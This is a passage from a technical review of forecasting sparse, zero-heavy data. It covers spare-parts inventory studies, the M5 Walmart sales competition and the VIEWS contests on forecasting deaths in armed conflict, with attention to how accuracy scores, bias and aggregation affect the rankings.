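| Croston | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 91% | 1.49 |

The differences in service are large, but many of the differences in accuracy are not. The researchers formed 31 groups of parts with similar demand and averaged each method's accuracy rank over the groups. The best 28 methods did not differ significantly in a standard test.

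Smoothing the original monthly data beat grouping the months for 70–88% of the parts, but this comparison also depends on the score. Shorter averaging windows did better for parts with sparser demand. By contrast, the theory in the previous section implies that longer memories give a lower squared error when demand is steady.

Absolute error could explain much of the discrepancy. A window with no demand gives a forecast of zero, so short windows, which are empty more often, produce more zero forecasts on the sparsest parts, where zero forecasts score best on absolute error. ADIDA had the best result in the table on complete orders.

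### Bias as hidden safety stock

The researchers attribute the reversal to the direction of each method's bias. They compared total forecasts with total demand over 12 months for a sample of 500 parts. Croston's method forecast an average of 8.9 units too many per part, ADIDA 8.5 too many and the Syntetos-Boylan method 7.3 too many, while TimesFM forecast 8.3 too few.

These biases are large relative to demand, which averages roughly nine units per part over six months across the whole panel. If the sample is typical, Croston's forecasts were about 50% too high. Dividing by an estimated interval, as Croston's method does, explains only a few percent of that with the usual smoothing constants. Falling demand is a more likely cause, because Croston's forecast doesn't change in months without demand.

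Under the ordering formula, every extra unit in the monthly forecast adds L + R units to the target stock. Suppose an imaginary part has demand in 30% of months, averaging two units when there is any, and sizes that vary as much as the median part's in this panel. The true rate is 0.6 units a month and the standard deviation is about 1.95. With a lead time of six months, monthly stock checks and a service target of 80%, the formula gives these results:

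| Monthly forecast | Target stock | Service target that gives the same stock with a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.4 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 8.5 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 10.6 | 89% |

A forecast that is 50% too high counts as an error in months without demand, but it also adds safety stock, so it has the same effect as a higher service target.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that multiplied TimesFM's forecasts for 500 parts by factors from 0.5 to 2. The original forecasts were too low and needed a factor of about 1.39 to remove the bias. Yet reducing them by a further quarter improved the MASE from 0.945 to 0.859, while the share of demand months served in full fell from 63.6% to 58.5%. A factor of 1.39 raised that share to 67.7%, with 76% more stock. Scaling changed only the level of the forecasts, so only the level can explain these differences.

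### Correcting Chronos-2

Chronos-2 is a pretrained model from Amazon. It first puts every series on a common scale (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, *Chronos-2*, 2025). It subtracts the mean of the past values, divides by their standard deviation, and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function similar to a logarithm that reduces the influence of extreme values. The network forecasts on this scale, and reversing the steps gives a forecast in units.

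The many zeros in a sparse series lower its mean. For the median part in the industrial panel, the average over months with demand is five times the average over all months. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan suspected that scaling by the mean and standard deviation of all months lowered the forecasts, so they calculated both from the nonzero months only. This change requires no retraining.

| | Original scaling | Nonzero months only |
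|---|---|---|
| MASE | 0.831 | 0.948 |
| Average error over the lead time, in units | −2.52 | −0.10 |
| Demand filled, 90% target | 77.5% | 92.0% |
| Complete orders | 54% | 63% |

"Demand filled" is the share of months with demand in which the stock covered all of it, averaged over parts. A part without demand during the test counts as 100%. Chronos-2 gained 14.5 percentage points on this measure, more than it gained in complete orders, where it only drew level with repeating the last value. The same correction raised demand filled for RAF parts from 60.7% to 77.8%.

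The scaling may not be the original cause of the low forecasts. Chronos-2 outputs quantiles from 1% to 99% and no mean. The median, if used as the point forecast, will usually be below the mean for skewed demand, however the model scales its input. Retraining may not help. The researchers tried 31 ways of fine-tuning the model on the industrial data and none was better than the original, possibly because training on so many zeros leads to forecasts close to zero.

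The correction raised average forecast demand over the lead time by about 37%, from 6.5 to 8.9 units. This is close to the factor that removed TimesFM's bias, but service improved much more than in that experiment. The two experiments used different models, parts and service targets, so they aren't strictly comparable. One possible reason is that changing the scale can raise a forecast of zero, while multiplying it cannot.

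### Is the accuracy score to blame?

The study uses a pooled form of MASE, which combines the errors from many parts and several forecast dates into one figure. The ranking of methods hardly changed when the researchers tried three denominators, based on forecasts that repeat the value from one, three or twelve months earlier.

That check doesn't address the main weakness of MASE on these data, which is that its numerator uses absolute error. For a part with 70% zeros and a mean below one unit a month, forecasting the true mean gives an absolute error 1.4 times that of forecasting zero. For this reason, Li, Kang and colleagues (2022) used the scaled squared error (RMSSE) instead of MASE when they tested combined forecasts on RAF parts and Walmart sales in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*.

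The reversal shows that methods with low absolute errors filled fewer orders. The TimesFM experiment suggests that estimating mean demand more accurately would still improve service, because removing the bias raised both the MASE and the service level.

Absolute error also penalises a surplus unit as much as a missing one. An 80% service target suits a firm that loses four times as much on a missing unit as on a surplus one, so even a perfect forecast of the median would be the wrong basis for its stock.

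### The ordering formula

Demand for these parts is far from normally distributed, so the researchers repeated the test with a rule that uses each method's own distribution of demand over the lead time. With an 80% target, the rule orders enough to cover demand in 80% of cases. The negative correlation between accuracy and demand filled strengthened from −0.59 to −0.70, so the normal approximation doesn't seem to cause the reversal.

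Periods with no demand also cause problems for rules of this kind. A related test combined Chronos-2's forecasts of demand size with a separate estimate of the chance of any demand. At a 70% target, the rule set the stock level to zero for 60.8% of the parts, because the combined distribution gave at least a 70% chance of no demand for them.

The square root in the original formula causes a different problem. Prak, Teunter and Syntetos (2017), in *On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted*, point out that if the estimated rate is too low, it is too low in every month of the lead time, so these errors add up instead of partly cancelling. The variance of the total error is therefore

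L · σ² + L² · (variance of the estimated rate)

where σ is now the true standard deviation of monthly demand. Multiplying the variance of a one-month error by L gives the second term only a factor of L instead of L². For a moving average of M months, the safety stock should be larger by a factor of √(1 + (L − 1)/(M + 1)). Over a seven-month period, that is 58% more for an average of three months, but only 8% more for an average of 36 months.

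The formula sets too little safety stock for short-memory methods like those that did well on error in the contract study. Some of the moving averages' poor service may therefore come from the ordering formula rather than from bias. Prak and colleagues derived the correction for steady demand, so it would probably understate the problem for parts whose demand is changing.

### Paying for the extra stock

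A high forecast acts like a higher service target, so a fairer comparison would give each method its own safety factor. When the researchers gave each method the factor that minimised its costs, the correlation weakened from −0.555 to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant. With the factor that maximised each method's service, it was −0.384. Much of the reversal therefore comes from using the same safety factor for every method.

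Retuning the safety factor didn't make up for forecasts that were too low. With the largest factor tested, TimesFM and the weighted moving average still filled only 57–63% of orders, while the methods that forecast too high filled 97–98%. Part of the reason may be that if a method estimates both the rate and the standard deviation of a part's demand as zero, the target stock stays at zero whatever the safety factor.

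The six methods that filled at least 80% of orders held 20–50% more stock than repeating the last value would require. Whether the extra stock is worth buying depends on the contract's penalties and the price of the parts. How the stock is distributed also matters. Moirai and the Syntetos-Boylan method held almost the same amount, but Moirai filled 72% of orders and the Syntetos-Boylan method filled 85%. Chronos-Bolt-small filled as many orders as the weighted moving average with little more than half the stock.

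In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026) simulated three years of truck-part failures in 48 scenarios. They trained seven methods on the first two years and combined the third year's costs of holding stock, ordering, rush deliveries and poor service into a single total.

| Method | MAE | RMSE | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croston | 0.52 | 0.67 | 740,000 |
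| Random forest | 0.43 | 0.59 | 750,000 |
| ARIMA | 0.53 | 0.68 | 750,000 |
| Syntetos-Boylan | 0.51 | 0.66 | 780,000 |
| TSB | 0.57 | 0.73 | 780,000 |
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.60 | 820,000 |
| Support vector regression | 0.50 | 0.64 | 840,000 |

Croston's method was the cheapest despite its higher errors, but random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, had the lowest RMSE and cost only about 1% more. Within scenarios, the average correlation with cost was −0.16 for MAE and −0.06 for RMSE. Accuracy was therefore almost unrelated to cost, which is a weaker result than if more accurate methods had consistently cost more. The researchers had also tuned every method to minimise MAE, which favours low forecasts on sparse series.

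### Other data

Because the firm's data are confidential, the researchers have released a synthetic substitute, the *Synthetic Intermittent Demand Benchmark* (2026), with 5,000 artificial parts over 60 months and a log of orders. On a later version, the correlation between accuracy and demand filled was −0.47. Other researchers can use the benchmark to check the calculations, but it isn't independent evidence, because the generator regenerates each part until it matches the real panel's zeros and demand sizes.

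On a sample of 500 RAF parts, the correlation was only −0.17. Industrial parts chosen to match the RAF ones still gave −0.42 to −0.47, so sparsity doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that on the RAF parts, the methods that forecast too high roughly balanced those that forecast too low. But this explanation is incomplete, because the methods split similarly on the industrial panel, where Croston-type methods forecast too high and several pretrained models too low.

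On monthly Walmart sales, where only about 5% of the values in the test year were zero, the correlation was positive (0.36). This fits earlier work on the same sales data. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, found that better accuracy generally reduced stock costs, although improving the ordering policy could save more. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated the costs of holding stock, ordering and losing sales, and found that accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best choice, especially for intermittent products and short lead times.

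## Walmart sales: from single products to whole states

The Walmart sales in those stock studies became public through M5, a forecasting competition that ran on the data-science website Kaggle from March to June 2020. The organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), describe it in *The M5 Accuracy competition*. Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, from January 2011 to June 2016. Each product in each store is one series, so there are 30,490 series. The 5,507 teams had to forecast all of them for the last 28 days, which the organisers had withheld. Teams could also use prices, holidays and the days on which shoppers could spend federal food benefits.

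The organisers then added up the forecasts by product, department, category, store and state, and scored the sums as well. The 12 levels of aggregation contain 42,840 series, from sales of one product in one store to total sales.

About 60% of the daily values at the finest level are zero, according to *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026). *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) reports 73%, with median sales of 0.45 units a day. The difference may come from the days before a product first went on sale, which appear as zeros in the raw records. Li and colleagues classed 22,206 of the series as intermittent and 5,359 as lumpy, using the demand categories described earlier, which leaves about one in ten as smooth or erratic.

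Adding up a product's sales across stores removes most of the zeros. If a product sells nothing on 60% of days in each store, and sales in different stores are independent, it sells nothing on 0.6³ = 22% of days in a state with three stores and on 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6% of days across all ten. The real percentages must be higher, because a product that sells badly in one store usually sells badly in the others. A department in one store has about 436 products on average, so its total is almost never zero on a day when the store is open.

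### How the contest scored forecasts

The contest used the scaled squared error (RMSSE) from the section on scores. For each series,

RMSSE = √(average squared error over the 28 days / average squared change from one day to the next in the past)

The denominator leaves out the days before the first sale. The final score is a weighted sum over all 42,840 series, called the WRMSSE:

WRMSSE = Σ wᵢ · RMSSEᵢ

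The weight wᵢ is one twelfth of the series' share of its level's dollar sales in the last 28 days before the forecast.

Makridakis and colleagues chose squared errors because the contest asked for average sales, and absolute errors would have favoured forecasts close to zero on series with so many zeros. For a product that sells an average of 0.45 units a day at random, the expected RMSSE is about 0.71 if the forecast is the true rate and 0.85 if it is zero.

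Each sparse product has very little weight, because the weights depend on dollar sales. At a price of $3, a product that sells 0.45 units a day brings in $38 over 28 days, while one that sells 30 a day brings in $2,520 and counts 67 times as much. The aggregation levels matter even more, because each of the twelve has the same total weight. The single series for all sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The nine levels from store departments upwards have three quarters of the weight, although they contain only 154 series.

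Slow products still affect the score through the totals. If forecasts for thousands of them are all slightly too low, the forecast totals at every higher level are too low as well.

Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the 50 best teams and the best benchmark giving every series equal weight. The winner came 13th in this ranking and the runner-up 47th, which suggests that both had done best on expensive, fast-selling products.

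### Where the leading entries gained

Exponential smoothing with automatic selection of trend and season was the best overall of the organisers' 24 benchmarks. It forecast each product in each store separately and added up the results. The table shows its score, the winner's score, and how much lower the errors of the two leading entries were.

| Level | Series | Benchmark | Winner | Winner's gain | Runner-up's gain |
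|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% | 56% |
| State | 3 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% | 43% |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% | 28% |
| Category | 3 | 0.478 | 0.277 | 42% | 49% |
| Department | 7 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% | 37% |
| Category in a state | 9 | 0.577 | 0.390 | 32% | 34% |
| Department in a state | 21 | 0.654 | 0.474 | 28% | 26% |
| Category in a store | 30 | 0.643 | 0.480 | 25% | 23% |
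| Department in a store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% | 18% |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% | −1% |
| Product in a state | 9,147 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4% | 1% |
| Product in a store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% | 1% |

The winner's gain on total sales looks a little larger than it should, because another benchmark, which used holidays and benefit days, did better there. It scored 0.350, which cuts the winner's lead to 43%. The top 50 teams showed the same pattern, beating the main benchmark on average by 40% for total sales and by 3% at the three product levels.

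At the finest level, the methods score similarly. The overall winner scored 0.884 (lower is better) and Croston's method scored 0.926. Ten other teams in the top 50 beat the winner at this level, but the best of them scored 0.875, about 1% lower. Grouping days before forecasting, as with the RAF parts, gave a score of 0.922.

Weekly patterns explain much of the difference between aggregation levels. A forecast that repeats sales from the same day a week earlier scored 0.560 on total sales, far better than the 0.900 of Croston's method, which does not model weekly patterns. For single products in single stores, the same forecast scored 1.176, far worse than Croston's method, because last Saturday's sales of a slow-selling product are mostly chance.

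The small gains at the bottom level and the large gains at the top come from the same forecasts. Teams submitted only the 30,490 product-store forecasts, and the organisers added them up. Suppose every product in every store sells 0.45 units a day at random, and a forecaster misses a 10% rise on Saturdays. For one product, this raises the Saturday RMSE by 0.2%. Across all 30,490 series, total sales average about 13,700 units with a standard deviation of 117. The missed rise is 1,372 units, so the RMSE of the total is nearly 12 times what it should be. Learning the Saturday rise would therefore barely improve the score for any one product but greatly improve the score for the total.

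RMSSE scores are not comparable across aggregation levels. Total sales swing strongly between weekdays and weekends, which makes the denominator of the RMSSE large and the score low. The difference between a score of 0.2 for total sales and 0.9 for single products is therefore partly due to the scaling.

### One model for many products

The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate at a South Korean university and had little forecasting experience. Im and most of the other leading teams whose methods are known used LightGBM, a program that builds gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts the data into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day is a Saturday or whether the price has fallen, and gives every case in a group the same forecast. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to reduce the error left by the earlier ones, and adds up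 their outputs.

The training data have a row for each product in each store on each day, with columns for recent sales, price, calendar and events. The same trees are trained on thousands of products, so the forecast for a product that sells once a month can include a weekend effect learned from the others. Croston's method uses only the product's own sales record, which is usually too short to show a weekend effect.

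Im trained 220 models on different parts of the data, some on a whole store and others on one category or department within a store. Half forecast one day at a time and treated those forecasts as recent sales when forecasting later days. The other half forecast all 28 days directly. Each product's final forecast was the average of six models.

Ma and Fildes (2021) tested this kind of model on more periods in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*. A single model trained on all 30,490 series had a slightly lower error at the finest level than models trained on parts of the data. Averaged over five test periods, the day-by-day version had an error of 0.833 when trained on all the series and 0.844 when trained separately on each store department.

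Januschowski, Wang and colleagues write in *Forecasting with trees* that the success of tree-based models surprised them. Neural networks were also competitive. The third-placed team averaged the forecasts of 43 of them.

### The Tweedie loss

A model also needs a loss, the quantity it minimises during training. Im and several other leading teams used one based on the Tweedie distribution. This describes a total made up of a random number of purchases, each of a random size. The number follows a Poisson distribution and the sizes follow a gamma distribution, so a day without purchases gives exactly zero. If μ is the mean, φ a measure of spread and p a power between 1 and 2, then

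variance = φ · μ^p

chance of a zero = e^(−μ^(2−p) / (φ · (2−p)))

For a product that averages 0.45 units a day and sells nothing on 73% of days, a Tweedie distribution with power p = 1.1 has a dispersion φ of 1.72 and a variance of 0.71. A Poisson distribution with the same mean would have a variance of 0.45 and only 64% zeros.

For actual sales y, the loss is

loss = −y · μ^(1−p) / (1−p) + μ^(2−p) / (2−p)

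and its slope with respect to the forecast μ is (μ − y) / μ^p. Averaged over many similar days, the slope is zero when μ equals average sales. The Tweedie loss therefore leads to forecasts of the mean, like squared error, and such forecasts can be added up.

For small misses, the Tweedie loss is roughly proportional to the squared error divided by μ^p, where μ is the product's expected sales. With p = 1.1, a miss of the same small size adds about 158 times as much to the loss for a product expected to sell 0.5 units a day as for one expected to sell 50. Squared error weights both misses equally, so the fast sellers, which have much larger errors, would dominate the training. The contest's score also divides each product's squared error by a measure of that product's variation, which may be one reason the Tweedie loss suited the contest.

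The zeros matter less than the name "zero-inflated" might suggest. The spread φ does not appear in the loss, so the fitted forecasts are the same whatever share of zeros φ implies.

The Tweedie loss is not essential either. The runner-up used a modified squared error, and the fifth-placed entry used a Poisson loss. In *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) tuned LightGBM on nine retail data sets. Their search selected the Tweedie loss for seven, including the M5 data, and the Poisson loss for two.

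### Adding up, splitting down and reconciling

A retailer needs forecasts that agree, so that the store forecasts add up to the state forecast. Bottom-up forecasting predicts the most detailed series and adds up the results. Top-down forecasting predicts the total and splits it by past shares. Middle-out forecasting predicts a level in between, then adds up to get the higher levels and splits to get the lower ones. Reconciliation forecasts every level separately and then adjusts the forecasts until they agree.

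Suppose separate models forecast 4 units for each of two stores and 10 for their total. If the total's forecast has twice the error variance of each store's, the methods give these results:

| Method | Store A | Store B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Top-down, equal shares | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reconciled | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Reconciliation chooses the numbers that add up and have the smallest sum of squared changes, with each change divided by the error variance of its forecast. In matrix form, with ŷ for the separate forecasts, W for the error variances and S for a table that records which stores belong to which total, the result is

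S (S′W⁻¹S)⁻¹ S′W⁻¹ ŷ

In the contest's benchmarks, exponential smoothing did better bottom-up (0.671) than top-down (0.720), while ARIMA did better top-down (0.796) than bottom-up (0.908). ARIMA's summed forecasts were almost as inaccurate for total sales as Croston's, probably because ARIMA found the weekly pattern in few of the sparse series.

In *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting*, Zhao and Abolghasemi (2024) compared the approaches at the three product levels. The table shows the MASE for LightGBM trained on all products together.

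| Method | Product | Product in a state | Product in a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts | 0.773 | 0.806 | 0.907 |
| Bottom-up | 0.799 | 0.818 | 0.907 |
| Top-down | 0.773 | 0.850 | 1.005 |
| Reconciled | 0.773 | 0.806 | 0.897 |

Top-down was clearly worst in the stores, where fixed shares don't reflect local differences. With a separate model for each product, bottom-up did best at every level. But low forecasts score well on MASE when series are sparse, so the last column is weak evidence about which method best forecasts average store sales.

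The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, used a method between bottom-up and top-down, described in *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (Anderer and Li, 2021). A neural network called N-BEATS forecast the 24 series at the top five levels. LightGBM forecast the products in each store, using only prices and the calendar as inputs. It was trained on a squared error whose slope was multiplied by λ whenever the forecast was too low, so a λ above 1 raises the forecasts and a λ below 1 lowers them. Anderer tried several values of λ and chose the one that brought the summed product forecasts closest to the neural network's forecast of total sales.

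The best λ was 1.16 in the practice period and 0.95 in the final period. The submission averaged five models with λ from 0.90 to 0.99. This adjustment changes forecasts proportionally more for slow-selling products than for fast-selling ones. With λ at 1.16, the best constant forecast rises by about 10% for a product that sells 0.45 units a day at random, but only about 1% for one that sells 20. Anderer and Li accept some loss of accuracy for individual products in return for better totals. Consistent with this, their entry ranked first among the top 50 for states, categories and departments, and 48th for products in stores.

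### Would the same teams win again?

Ma and Fildes tested several methods on five consecutive 28-day periods in 2016, the last of which was used in the contest. Their middle-out method forecast sales for the 70 store departments with LightGBM, then divided each forecast among the department's products by their share of sales in the previous four weeks. The first two columns of results give the lowest and highest scores over the five periods.

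| Method | All sales | Product in a store | Average of all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, day by day | 0.213–0.589 | 0.814–0.867 | 0.612 |
| Bottom-up, 28 days directly | 0.188–0.565 | 0.827–0.872 | 0.608 |
| Im's average of six models | 0.201–0.540 | 0.823–0.866 | 0.584 |
| Middle-out | 0.220–0.410 | 0.819–0.885 | 0.563 |
| Middle-out and bottom-up, reconciled | 0.220–0.410 | 0.817–0.865 | 0.556 |

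The bottom-up models were reliable for single products but erratic for totals. In the contest period, the direct version was the best of five methods on total sales and the day-by-day version was the worst. Four weeks earlier, the day-by-day version was the best and the direct version the worst. Im's method won in the contest period but was less accurate than middle-out in the other four test periods. Ma and Fildes call the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend using several test periods in future contests.

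They trace the instability to errors that products share. The variance of the error in a total is

sum of the products' error variances + 2 · sum of the covariances between pairs of products

Training on single products reduces the error variance of each series but ignores the correlations between their errors. With 30,490 series of equal error variance, an average correlation of only 0.001 makes the RMSE of the total 5.6 times as large as it would be with independent errors. Hot weather or a missed holiday could easily produce such a correlation in one month and not in the next.

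Reconciliation worked when the input forecasts were good. Combining middle-out forecasts for the upper nine levels with bottom-up forecasts for the product levels kept the strengths of both. When Ma and Fildes reconciled weaker regression forecasts for all 12 levels, the result was worse in all five periods than adding up the regression forecasts for products.

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, stressed how well the simple methods had done. Only 7.5% of teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark, and the winner had a lower squared error than the benchmark on just 58.5% of series. Kolassa suspects this is partly because Walmart keeps prices steady and runs few promotions. A method that uses promotion data should gain more at a shop with frequent promotions.

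Kolassa also doubts that small gains in forecast accuracy for single products reduce stock much. If a shop can order only in packs of 8, forecasts of 4 and 6 units lead to the same order. Of 929 products at a European retailer, only 168 came individually, and 381 came in cartons of 12.

In a parallel M5 contest, teams forecast ranges instead of averages. Kolassa added a benchmark that used only each series' past distribution of daily sales, without trend, season or price. At the finest level, the benchmark was competitive with the top 50 teams and scored 0.312, compared with 0.360 for a Poisson distribution (lower is better). It was not competitive at higher levels, where trends and weekly patterns matter.

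### Work on the data since 2025

Newer methods show the same difference between levels. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* tests forecasts that copy earlier stretches of a series. Copying helped for store and department totals but never for single products in single stores, where a simple copying rule did 60% worse than the model it was meant to improve. It therefore makes sense to start from the upper levels, as *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) does. It fits forecasting models only to the 154 series at the upper nine levels and splits their predictive distributions down to the products.

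In *AME-TS*, Wang, Xue and colleagues at Amazon (2026) took a pretrained forecasting model and trained it further on the M5 data. The model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each stretch of a series. During the original training, they encouraged different experts to specialise in sparse, seasonal, trending or predictable series. These specialisations changed much less during the extra training than those in a standard model of this kind. They report strong accuracy on the M5 data both with and without the extra training.

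Iyer and Dabbeeru forecast at the finest level and summed the forecasts for higher levels. They used LightGBM and a neural network that carries a description of each product forward through planned prices and promotions. The simple average of the two models' forecasts had the lowest error in 22 of 27 combinations of level and data set. For products left out of its training, LightGBM forecast only two thirds of actual sales on some data sets. It did much better when the researchers removed the product's label from its inputs.

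The choice of test series also affects the results. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* excludes 1,587 M5 series that had no sales in the 56 days before the test period but some during it. On these series, 5% of the total, a forecast of zero looks most reasonable beforehand but is wrong.

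## Deaths in armed conflict: countries against grid cells

The Walmart contest scored one set of product forecasts at every level of aggregation. Two contests on forecasting deaths in armed conflict set separate tasks for countries and for grid cells, and the second contest scored whole forecast distributions. The organisers run VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which publishes monthly forecasts of these deaths. VIEWS is based at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, and the British, German and Canadian governments use its forecasts.

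The coarse unit is one country in one month, and the fine unit is one grid cell in one month. A cell measures half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, or about 55 km across near the equator. In the second contest, the countries covered the whole world and the 13,110 cells covered Africa and the Middle East. No deaths were recorded in 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months.

The counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which compiles them mostly from news reports. Both contests used deaths in state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government. According to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022), the cell size matches the estimated precision of the recorded locations. Using cells also avoids relying on district and province borders, which change over time.

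### The first contest and the forecast of no change

The first contest asked 15 teams to forecast the months from October 2020 to March 2021 in Africa, using data up to August 2020. The teams also forecast each month of 2017–2019 as a test. The target was the change in deaths on a logarithmic scale. If Y is the number of deaths in a month and s is the number of months ahead, from 2 to 7, the target is

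ln(Y now + 1) − ln(Y s months earlier + 1)

On this scale, a rise from 100 to 270 deaths counts about the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. Adding 1 allows for months with no deaths, because zero has no logarithm. It also makes a rise from 0 deaths to 1 count as much as a rise from 100 to 201.

The main score was the mean squared error. The organisers added some scores of their own, including TADDA, which combines the absolute error with a penalty for forecasting a change in the wrong direction. Another, for grid cells, gave partial credit to forecasts that placed the violence slightly too early or too late, or in a nearby cell.

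*United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) reports that combining all the teams' forecasts gave better results than the average single model. In a blog post that December, *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) wrote that models could predict changes better than a baseline. The organisers were less favourable in their later article on the second contest, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025), which says that most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change on common scores.

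A forecast of no change does well here for much the same reason as a forecast of zero in other sparse data. Most places have no deaths in one month and none a few months later, so no change is exactly right. TADDA is based on absolute error, so it favours forecasts of the median change, which is zero. The no-change forecast had the best average TADDA of all the models. Many teams had tuned their models to the mean squared error instead, so they forecast small changes that TADDA penalised.

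### From single numbers to distributions

For the second contest, the organisers asked for predictive distributions. A single number is least useful for a place that has been peaceful but might not stay so, which is where a warning matters most. The most likely number of deaths there is zero, even if the place is dangerous. The mean doesn't help much either, because a mean of 1.2 deaths could describe a place that has one or two deaths every month or one with a 1% chance of 120 deaths and otherwise none.

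The 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. Each forecast consisted of up to 1,000 possible death counts, called draws. If 900 of 1,000 draws are zero, the forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths. Teams could instead submit a single number, which the organisers turned into a Poisson distribution with that mean. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) warn in their preprint that this method probably understates the uncertainty.

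The teams forecast every month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. A single year has few violent months, so they also forecast the years 2018 to 2023, each time using only data up to the previous October. The organisers stopped using logarithms and scored the number of deaths itself, because they thought this would reward models that forecast more than zero.

### The CRPS and two secondary scores

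The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and let y be the number that actually occurred. The score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) is 0 for values below y and 1 from y upwards. It measures the squared gap between the forecast and a perfect forecast that puts all its probability on y. Lower is better.

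In the organisers' example, a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, so F(x) is 0.9 from 0 to 101 and 1 after that. If nobody dies, F(x) for a perfect forecast is 1 everywhere from 0 up, so the gap is 0.1 over a distance of 101 and the score is 0.1² × 101 = 1.01. If 101 people die, F(x) for a perfect forecast is 0 until 101, so the gap is 0.9 over the same distance and the score is 0.9² × 101 = 81.81.

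*The geometry of conflict* (2026) calls the CRPS the probabilistic counterpart of the mean absolute error. The CRPS equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number, so the average CRPS of the zero forecast is the average number of deaths. The CRPS is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they believe, whereas the mean absolute error on sparse data rewards them for reporting zero.

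One of the two secondary scores is a binned log score. The basic log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is infinite if the forecast gave that outcome no probability, which happens easily with 1,000 draws and counts in the thousands. The organisers therefore sorted the counts into 11 bins, namely 0, 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, 11–25, 26–50, 51–100, 101–250, 251–500, 501–1,000 and more than 1,000. They also added one artificial draw to each bin. If n of the 1,000 real draws fall in the same bin as the outcome,

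binned log score = −log₂((n + 1) / 1,011)

The other secondary score uses the range that contains the middle 90% of the draws, from a lower limit L to an upper limit U:

interval score = (U − L) + 20 × (distance from the outcome to the range, if it falls outside)

The table applies the three scores to the forecast above, to a second forecast from the organisers' example, and to the zero forecast.

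| Forecast | Actual deaths | CRPS | Binned log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 0, 10% on 101 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.17 | 101 |
| | 101 | 81.81 | 3.32 | 101 |
| 50% on 0, 50% on 120 | 0 | 30 | 1.01 | 120 |
| | 101 | 30 | 1.01 | 120 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| | 101 | 101 | 9.98 | 2,020 |

The binned log score doesn't depend on how far draws outside the outcome's bin are from the outcome. Draws in the same bin also count equally, so 120 is as good as 101. The score can't exceed 9.98, which a forecast of zero gets whether it missed one death or 10,000. The score therefore shows whether a forecast allowed for violence of about the right size, and a few enormous events can't dominate the average. But 1,100 deaths and 50,000 count as the same outcome.

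The interval score does the opposite for large events, because every death above the upper limit adds a 20-point penalty. But if a forecast gives less than a 5% chance of any deaths, its range runs from 0 to 0 and it gets the same score as the zero forecast. The organisers considered a wider range, such as 99%, but found that 1,000 draws are too few to estimate its limits accurately when the counts vary so much.

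### Forecasting from past values

The organisers provided several benchmark forecasts. One always forecasts zero. Another draws from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the last known monthly count. A third, which they call "conflictology", uses the counts from the past 12 months as its 12 draws. A fourth, for grid cells, adds the past 12 months of counts from the surrounding cells, for 108 draws in all. The last draws at random from 20 years of records from all places, so every place gets almost the same forecast.

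Hegre and colleagues give these average scores for 2018–2023:

| Benchmark | Countries: CRPS | Log score | Interval score | Cells: CRPS | Log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 56.84 | 1.59 | 1,137 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 8.98 |
| Last value | 158.16 | 1.14 | 3,137 | 2.15 | 0.13 | 42.39 |
| Past 12 months | 49.36 | 0.65 | 874 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 10.03 |
| Past 12 months and neighbours | | | | 0.45 | 0.09 | 8.61 |
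| All places, 20 years | 56.17 | 1.14 | 1,101 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 8.98 |

Forecasts based on the past 12 months had a CRPS 13% lower than the zero forecast for countries but 13% higher for grid cells. Adding data from neighbouring cells only brought the grid-cell forecasts level with the zero forecast.

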